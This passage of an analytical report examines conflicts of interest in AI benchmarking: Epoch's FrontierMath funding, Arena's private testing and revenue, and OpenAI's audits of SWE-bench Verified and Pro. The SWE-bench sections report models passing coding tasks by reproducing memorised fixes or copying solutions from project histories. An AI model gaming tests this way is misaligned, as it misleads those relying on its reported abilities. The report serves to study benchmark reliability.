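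Even an honest holder of test questions finds it hard to keep them secret while using them. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the developer each question. Truong and colleagues warn that the developer can record the question and later train on it. For data security, Epoch ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's computers. It couldn't do this with GPT-5.2 Pro, which it tested by hand on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI therefore received the held-back Tier 4 questions without their solutions, though it may never have looked at the questions.

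Another approach is to keep the questions secret only until the test is over. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave ten new research problems to five AI systems in October 2026. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers then published the problems, human and AI solutions, referees' reports and costs. Anyone can now check the marking, and contamination no longer matters because the next round will use different problems. But each round needs new problems and a panel of experts, and ten problems are too few to separate systems of similar ability. Epoch, by contrast, can run its 300 or so problems on every new model without needing a mathematician to mark the answers.

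### Epoch's disclosures and new tests since 2025

Sevilla's June 2025 response to the affair included new rules for Epoch. It would own any benchmarks it developed in future and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by charging every company for access. It would also tell all contributors who was funding the work and name the funders of every benchmark it released. The ownership rule did not apply to FrontierMath, including Tier 4, which was about to be released. OpenAI kept its exclusive access, but Epoch now discloses this beside the scores. The disclosure also appears where others republish the scores, such as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

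OpenAI has remained a client. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two payments from the company in 2026, one for an audit of the FrontierMath data and one connected with a new set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also paid Epoch for work since 2024. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, above all from Coefficient Giving, which has given about $48 million since 2022, including almost $23 million in October 2026. Epoch publishes the size of its larger donations but not of its contracts, so readers can't work out how much of its income comes from OpenAI.

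Paying Epoch does not guarantee a flattering result. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and gave it free computing, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Epoch disclosed the payment, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and reported that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. A client that could suppress results would probably have suppressed that score, though one unflattering score can't show that clients never influence Epoch.

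By late 2026 the original FrontierMath was close to the end of its useful life. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, although Anthropic had no access to the private problems. Any advantage OpenAI got from its access was not enough to keep it in first place. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

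Epoch has since moved towards problems that nobody has solved, so there is no stored answer to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot set of 14, called Open Problems, with a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. One of them asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians have failed to find one, but a program can quickly check whether a proposed polynomial qualifies. Epoch publishes the problems, sells access to the checking programs, and has promised everyone the same terms of access. The method suits only problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch must also remove each problem once somebody solves it, and it warns that some may have no solution.

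Another extension reduces the need to trust Epoch's marking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Anyone with a copy of a proof can check it in Lean, regardless of who paid for the test. The check doesn't show whether the model found the idea itself or took it from an obscure paper, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't solve this problem.

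## Arena, a ranking that sells services to the companies it ranks

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Visitors ask their own questions, so Arena has no fixed set of problems for a developer to buy, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, and no stored answers to leak. But developers can privately test many versions of a model on Arena before releasing one, and Arena gives them conversations from those tests. Since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to the companies it ranks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became LMArena when they formed a company in 2025, and Arena in 2026.

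### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a "battle".

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams and video-game players. It gives every model a positive number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

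*P*(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A computer calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 battles against model B, and B wins 100 of its 150 against model C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A is three times as strong as C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 75% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

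Arena converts strengths into points so that a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. In the example, A is about 70 points above B and 191 above C. Small gaps mean little to a user because a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51.4% of its battles against the model below it.

The method assumes that the battles are a fair sample of each model's performance, that the kind of question stays roughly the same, and that shared opponents link every model to every other.

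*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that software developers are over-represented among Arena's visitors, who cast the votes. It cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The votes may therefore not reflect what a company needs from a model for its legal department.

### Private tests, unequal traffic and removed models

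*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed outside study of Arena. It draws on records of about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors, including all three corresponding authors, worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclose that they had submitted models to Arena and began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Cohere had a commercial reason to find fault with the ranking, but outsiders can check much of the evidence against public records.

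Arena did not publish the number of versions that each developer tested in private. To estimate this, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and none to university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Some attributions may be wrong, because models don't always identify their maker correctly. The period also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so Meta may look more unusual than it would over a whole year. Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* listed errors in the study but did not dispute the figure of 27.

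The study suggests that the practice may be older. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead on the 21st. Developing a new model takes much longer than a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once.

Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. The busiest OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from Reka, a small developer, never exceeded 3.3%. More battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more questions from real people, which it can use to improve its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Developers who ran their models on their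 own computers saw every question visitors asked those models. Those who relied on another company to host their models could often request only a fifth of the conversations.

LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the most new data to companies that are already ahead.

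The study's last main complaint is about the removal of models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, whose makers also release more of the material behind them. The gap between the groups is modest, so the complaint about lack of notice seems stronger than the one about bias against open models.

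A removed model keeps the score it earned on older questions, even as the questions change. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was unusually good at Russian but left the battles in 2023 would have gained nothing from the increase. Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four invented models, and removing one halfway through changed the order of the others. But they had given one model a 90% chance of beating another on the first type of task and only a 20% chance on the second, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but not how much they distorted Arena's.

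### Luck and tuning in the best of 27

Private testing helps a developer partly through luck. Even if Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, their scores would have differed, because each score rests on a limited number of votes. After *n* battles against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 347/√*n* points, or about 6 points after 3,000 battles. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version would score about 13 points too high. After 1,000 battles, the error would be about 22 points.

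A 13-point advantage corresponds to winning about 52% of battles, which few users would notice, but it can still move a model up the ranking when many scores are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the results are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish the better of two scores benefits from such chance differences.

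The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing more versions raised the best score, but it gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions rather than measured it, so the result depends on that choice. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good versions, so LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone.

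Arena's main defence is that it publishes scores only for models the public can use and keeps collecting votes after their release. Luck in the early votes matters less as new votes come in, so Arena is right that luck cannot keep a popular model at the top for long. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, an error of 13 points from 3,000 votes shrinks to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. If it discarded the old votes, the error would disappear immediately.

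Real versions differ in quality, however, so part of the advantage remains after new votes. Suppose the 27 versions differ in how much they appeal to Arena's visitors, with a standard deviation of 15 points. After 3,000 votes for each, the best will score about 33 points above the average version. About 5 of those points come from luck and will disappear with new votes, while the 28 that come from real appeal will remain. A rival that submits a single version, chosen without knowing what Arena's visitors like, gets no such gain on average. The developer with 27 versions can also study the conversations, build new versions from the winner, and select again.

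Arena considers this a benefit. "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," it wrote in its reply. In a post introducing the company, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when pre-release testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This argument is good if people elsewhere want what Arena's visitors want, but weaker if the voters reward something that has little effect on how useful an answer is, such as a friendly tone. More votes from the same visitors cannot show which is true.

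Singh and colleagues looked for evidence by training a small Cohere model three times, changing only the mix of training material. An OpenAI model then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors.

| Share of Arena conversations in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a broad exam |
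|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score hardly changed. If human voters had reacted the same way, the model would have gained about 200 points on Arena's scale. LMArena replied that no humans voted in this experiment and that ArenaHard is a fixed test, unlike Arena. Singh and colleagues had justified using ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of question, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena. Companies with popular chatbots also have many conversations of their own, so Arena's conversations would probably help their models less than Cohere's small model.

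The gain may still have been useful outside Arena, despite the exam result. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model could become a much better conversation partner without learning more facts. Stronger evidence would come from people using the three models for their own work without knowing which is which.

Some of the advantage may come from earlier exposure to the same questions. Of the questions Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Letting the public ask anything therefore reduces contamination but doesn't remove it.

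### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

New votes correct a score only if the ranked model is the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranking listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". On 8 April Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Arena that Meta had customised this model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer. Developers could not download this version, so more votes would have made its score more precise without measuring the model they could use.

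The experimental version may have come out of the 27 private tests, which would have let Meta find out what voters liked. Yann LeCun later admitted that Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks, which is consistent with this explanation. But customising a model for Arena differs from testing many equally good versions and picking the one that scores highest by luck, and a developer could customise a model with a single submission.

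Arena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for public inspection, promised to tighten its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site to be scored separately. It later told Singh and colleagues in a reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Even if that was the policy, Arena had not made sure that Meta followed it.

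### Arena's corrections and new rules

Arena's reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* also listed what it considered factual errors. One was the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when by Arena's count open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The study reports that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

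The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy" for a few favoured companies. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, first published in March 2024, mentioned preview tests with both commercial and open-source developers. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy did not. Readers of the 2024 policy could therefore have known about preview tests without realising that a company could run 27 of them.

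Arena says that large companies test more because they develop more models, and that any developer may do the same if Arena has the capacity. It also says that in 2025 it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere versions on the main ranking and say they submitted these for their study, before which Cohere had run no private tests. The nine tests show that Arena let a critic use the system, but they don't show that smaller developers had known about it earlier.

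Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares the study's recommendations with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Developers receive private results and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple versions, subject to capacity |
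| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that newer or cheaper ones have overtaken |
| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list of retired models |

Arena has therefore accepted the demand for a list of removals but still lets developers choose which of their private versions to release. It has also changed how it labels early scores. Under the 2025 rules, LMArena marked a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and kept the label until 2,000 new votes had come in. The 2026 policy is stricter because it applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously, but it removes the label after "enough" new votes, without giving a number.

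The new policy responds more directly to the Llama 4 episode. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. The rule would probably have caught Meta's experimental version, but it wouldn't stop a company from tuning a model for Arena's voters and then releasing that same model.

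Arena also says its calculations adjust for unequal numbers of battles, so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. This adjustment can correct the scores, but it does not affect which developers receive the conversations. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers, and says it does so to help them improve their models.

### From university project to $3.1 billion company

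Arena's founders announced in April 2025 that the project would become a company. They promised that the ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. They had not settled on a business model but were considering charging developers for evaluations. The practices that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes began before Arena sold such a service, so income from it cannot explain them. But Arena already depended on developers for access to the newest models, without which the site would have had little to attract visitors.

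In May 2025 Arena announced that it had raised $100 million from investors. On 16 September it launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*. AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Arena promised to use the same method for all models and to reserve a significant part of its resources for open ones. Within a week, the data supplier Scale AI launched a competing ranking, also based on votes, as Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported.

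The investment firm Felicis, which owns part of Arena, says that "the world's leading model developers" use the paid service. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* says that AI companies want practical advice on how to improve their models, while other businesses want to know which model suits them best. It names no customers and doesn't say how much of Arena's income comes from companies on the ranking, so readers can't check whether Arena depends on one or two of them.

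Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, so Arena was taking in roughly $8 million a month and had not yet earned $100 million in a year. Its chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to regular payments.

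This way of charging gives Arena a reason to want more testing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that the pricing ties Arena's growth to how actively developers test and release models. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three private versions at a time, which could reduce Arena's revenue if developers responded by buying fewer evaluations. Arena had already declined to set such a limit before it had a product to sell, so the revenue may only have strengthened an existing preference.

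There is no public evidence that a developer can buy a higher score. Visitors don't know which models they are judging, so Arena would have to alter the votes or the calculation to sell one. Outsiders can check the arithmetic using the ranking code and partial data that Arena publishes, though Singh and colleagues found that the published data leave out private battles. Selling scores would also put Arena's business at risk, since developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect rules that Arena can defend on other grounds, such as how many private tests to allow, which models to show most often and when to retire a model.

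In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion. At the same time, Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI systems depart from human values in real use. A poor result on this index could embarrass a developer more than dropping a few places in a popularity ranking, and some of the developers affected may be paying customers of Arena.

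### Investors with stakes on both sides

Some of Arena's owners have also invested in companies that it ranks. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures jointly led the October round, and Andreessen Horowitz, an earlier investor, took part again. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in Elon Musk's xAI in 2024. Venture firms seldom publish the size of their holdings or say when they sell them, so it is unclear how much money they have at stake today.

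The University of California's investment arm jointly led Arena's funding round in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Researchers at the university's Berkeley campus, where Arena began, have had models on the ranking. According to Singh and colleagues, Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute together received less than 1% of Arena's data. That figure predates the university's investment, but it gives no sign that Arena favoured Berkeley.

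An investor that owns shares in both Arena and Anthropic would want Anthropic's models to rank highly and people to trust Arena. These aims conflict if a change to Arena's rules helps Anthropic but damages Arena's reputation. Anthropic is worth many times as much as Arena, so an investor with a similar percentage of each could gain from the change even if Arena lost value. The investor would still have to persuade Arena's managers, who have their own shares and reputations to protect. No public evidence shows that an investor has tried to do this.

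Investors with shares in several leading developers have less reason to favour one over another. Lightspeed, for example, has backed both xAI and Anthropic, so it might gain little if one overtook the other. But both companies can afford to test many versions of a model, and both benefit from rules that allow it. University laboratories and small developers usually cannot afford such testing, so their interests are most likely to conflict with the investors' over limits on private testing, which Arena has declined to set.

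## SWE-bench, a university coding test that companies took up and revised

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix bugs in real software. University researchers created it, but OpenAI, whose models compete on it, has had as much influence over how developers use it. In August 2024 OpenAI released a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified, and developers came to routinely report scores on it when announcing leading models. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting those scores and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July.

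### How the test works

Many programmers develop software in public on GitHub, a website where anyone can open an "issue" to report a fault or request a feature. GitHub calls a proposed change to the code a "pull request". Pull requests often include unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right result.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), most of them at Princeton University, turned these public records into a benchmark called SWE-bench. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, provided that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

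In each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, a file of changes to the code. A computer applies the patch and runs unit tests that the model hasn't seen. The model solves the task only if the tests for the fault now pass and the tests for the rest of the software, typically about 50, still pass. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines. The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

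The benchmark took little work to build because programmers had already written the problems, solutions and tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix could fail even if it worked. The solutions were also on the public web, where AI developers collect training data. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing models' scores on issues from before and after the start of 2023, and most models did about equally well on both. But the scores were so low that this comparison could have detected only a large effect.

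### From research paper to standard score

SWE-bench attracted little attention until the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI programmer, according to *State of code evals after SWE-bench*, Latent Space's interview with co-author John Yang. Cognition published a report on Devin's results, and other companies began to compete for higher scores. By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the tasks.

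OpenAI also used SWE-bench in safety testing, to track how well its models could work without supervision. This was part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Its staff found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to a model's ability, which could make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) describes how the company addressed this with help from the benchmark's creators. For OpenAI, 93 software developers checked a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sample for tests that might fail a correct solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions, so many tasks had both problems. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining 540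 or so, including as many of the hardest as it could.

One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a library for machine learning. A user had reported that the software ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to make the software display a warning word for word, including the version that would remove the setting. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

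OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new version, up from 16% in the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. But judging by the two scores, GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that its strict rule probably removed some sound ones.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, attributes the popularity of SWE-bench Verified to its scoring. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, she says that a computer can check solutions quickly without human help and that the results are easy to compare across the industry. Buyers also routinely consider outside benchmark scores when choosing a model, according to a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

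The academics gained citations, influence and new supporters. Their 2023 paper acknowledges the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle. The SWE-bench website now also acknowledges OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Arena and xAI.

These scores were not fully comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some tasks did not run reliably on their computers. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 72% to 76% on all 500, but the real effect was probably much smaller. When Epoch AI left out 16 tasks that did not run reliably, GPT-5 Mini's score changed by only 0.1 points.

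Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that giving a model more or less computing capacity on Terminal-Bench, another coding test, changed its score by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

A passing score also doesn't mean that programmers would want the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of such projects rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the tests. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so some of these rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR also thinks better instructions might help models meet the reviewers' standards.

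### OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and successive models sometimes differed by a tenth of a point. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave faulty tests and contamination as reasons to stop using the benchmark.

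OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, although these had passed the 2024 review. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. A further 5.1% had other problems.

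The 59.4% figure is a share of the tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, slightly above the best result at the time. The benchmark's creators put the highest meaningful score at 87–95%, according to Latent Space. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

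The evidence of contamination began with OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, involving the popular website-building tool Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either way its score partly measured memory. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

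OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question each model over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen parts of the benchmark. However, OpenAI published examples rather than the number of tasks each model remembered, so it is unclear how much contamination raised each company's score.

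### The short life of SWE-bench Pro as a successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test by the data supplier Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The tasks were longer and more varied, and OpenAI had found much less contamination in them. The choice did not obviously favour OpenAI, since Latent Space noted that even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher on Pro than OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

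Other developers followed only in part. Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai advertised Pro scores in 2026, according to Hyrax (2026), the blog of a software vendor. But Anthropic also kept reporting SWE-bench Verified. Its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores on both tests, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged possible memorisation on some problems. In April OpenAI added a similar warning to GPT-5.5's score on Pro. Ganhotra criticises both companies for recognising the problem and publishing the scores anyway.

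A company that drops a familiar test while its rivals keep it may seem to be hiding a poor result. It also can no longer use that test to compare its new models with its older ones. For these reasons, a test can stay in use long after models have outgrown it. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) described HellaSwag, a test from 2019, as still popular, although its makers had designed it for far weaker systems.

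OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination but had not yet audited its tasks the way it had audited those in SWE-bench Verified. The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 Pro tasks and urged readers not to switch. The problem it found most often was that the tests barely checked the required function. In one task, Scale AI had copied tests from a version of a program in which "is not one of" wrongly worked like "is one of", so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

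OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark without naming a replacement.

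Leading models had meanwhile gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a test with so many faults. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, should mostly have rejected correct solutions, yet the best model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. Models must therefore have passed some of these faulty tasks by guessing or already knowing what the hidden tests required. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes.

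The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that in mid-June Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. With the change, it rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

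OpenAI thus had a reason to want Pro dropped. The headline of *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, accused the company of disowning the benchmark as soon as xAI's Grok 4.5 pulled ahead. The timing doesn't settle whether that was the reason, since OpenAI was already trailing on Pro when it recommended the test in February. Artificial Analysis and the LessWrong auditor had also both found serious problems before OpenAI did, so the faults were real even if losing made OpenAI more willing to look for them.

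### When a contestant audits the test

The way OpenAI chose which tasks to check also affects whom an audit can help. Its three audits differed in this respect.

| Benchmark and date | Tasks that engineers reviewed | How OpenAI chose them | Reviewers per task | Share of reviewed tasks with serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1,699 of 2,294 | At random | 3 | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500 | o3 did not consistently solve them | At least 6 | 59.4% |
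| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 5 | 87% |

The random choice in 2024 gave OpenAI little opportunity to favour its own models. The February 2026 audit started from tasks that o3 had failed, so it could find faults that had lowered OpenAI's score but not those that had lowered only its rivals' scores. It would also have missed tests so lenient that o3 passed them with a poor solution. Deleting the 82 faulty tasks would probably have raised o3's score more than that of a rival that had failed different tasks, but OpenAI did not release a version without them.

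The best defence of OpenAI's role is that the work was necessary and few others could have paid for it. The 2024 review alone took about 5,100 assessments. Glaese says each task needed three reviewers because they had to understand the surrounding code as well as the problem and its solution. A university group would have struggled to hire 93 developers. The work also went against some of OpenAI's interests, because it made the company's models look more capable in a safety test and later revealed that GPT-5.2 had an unfair advantage.

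Outsiders can check much of this evidence because the tasks are public. In 2024 OpenAI also published every reviewer's ratings, which let other researchers disagree with its choices. Ganhotra points out that in 2026 it did not publish a list of faulty tasks for either benchmark. Without one, nobody can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone or see which company's models the faults hurt most. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a separate score for any part of a test that is more reliable.

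Finding faults has also become easier. The LessWrong auditor used Anthropic's Claude to examine the tasks. A reader of the post said they had checked all of Pro and found 15–24% of it unsolvable, and that they had told the benchmark's makers but received no reply. OpenAI's advantage now lies less in finding faults than in getting other companies to act on them. Latent Space called the February announcement "an authoritative move that only OpenAI could have made".

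No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified, and companies are making many of the new ones. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE", an internal test that outsiders cannot inspect, and gave no results for other companies' models. In May 2026, members of the original SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which tests whether models can recreate whole programs. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard developed it, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

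Cognition, whose Devin launch helped make SWE-bench popular, now runs its own leaderboard. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a test with harder tasks and stricter standards for code quality than the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. The company published results for its own model, SWE-2, on both versions. Of the six models with scores on both, SWE-2 came third on the old version, with 50.0%, and last on the new one, with 23.9%.

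## Humanity's Last Exam and the data suppliers that write tests

Scale AI, the data supplier that made SWE-bench Pro, also built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The exam, released in January 2025, is one of the best-known AI benchmarks and has 2,500 questions on academic subjects from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. Developers report the score as a sign of how much expert knowledge their models have. Scale's main business is selling developers work done by people, including experts, so it stands to gain when an exam written by experts makes models look weak.

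### How the makers chose the questions

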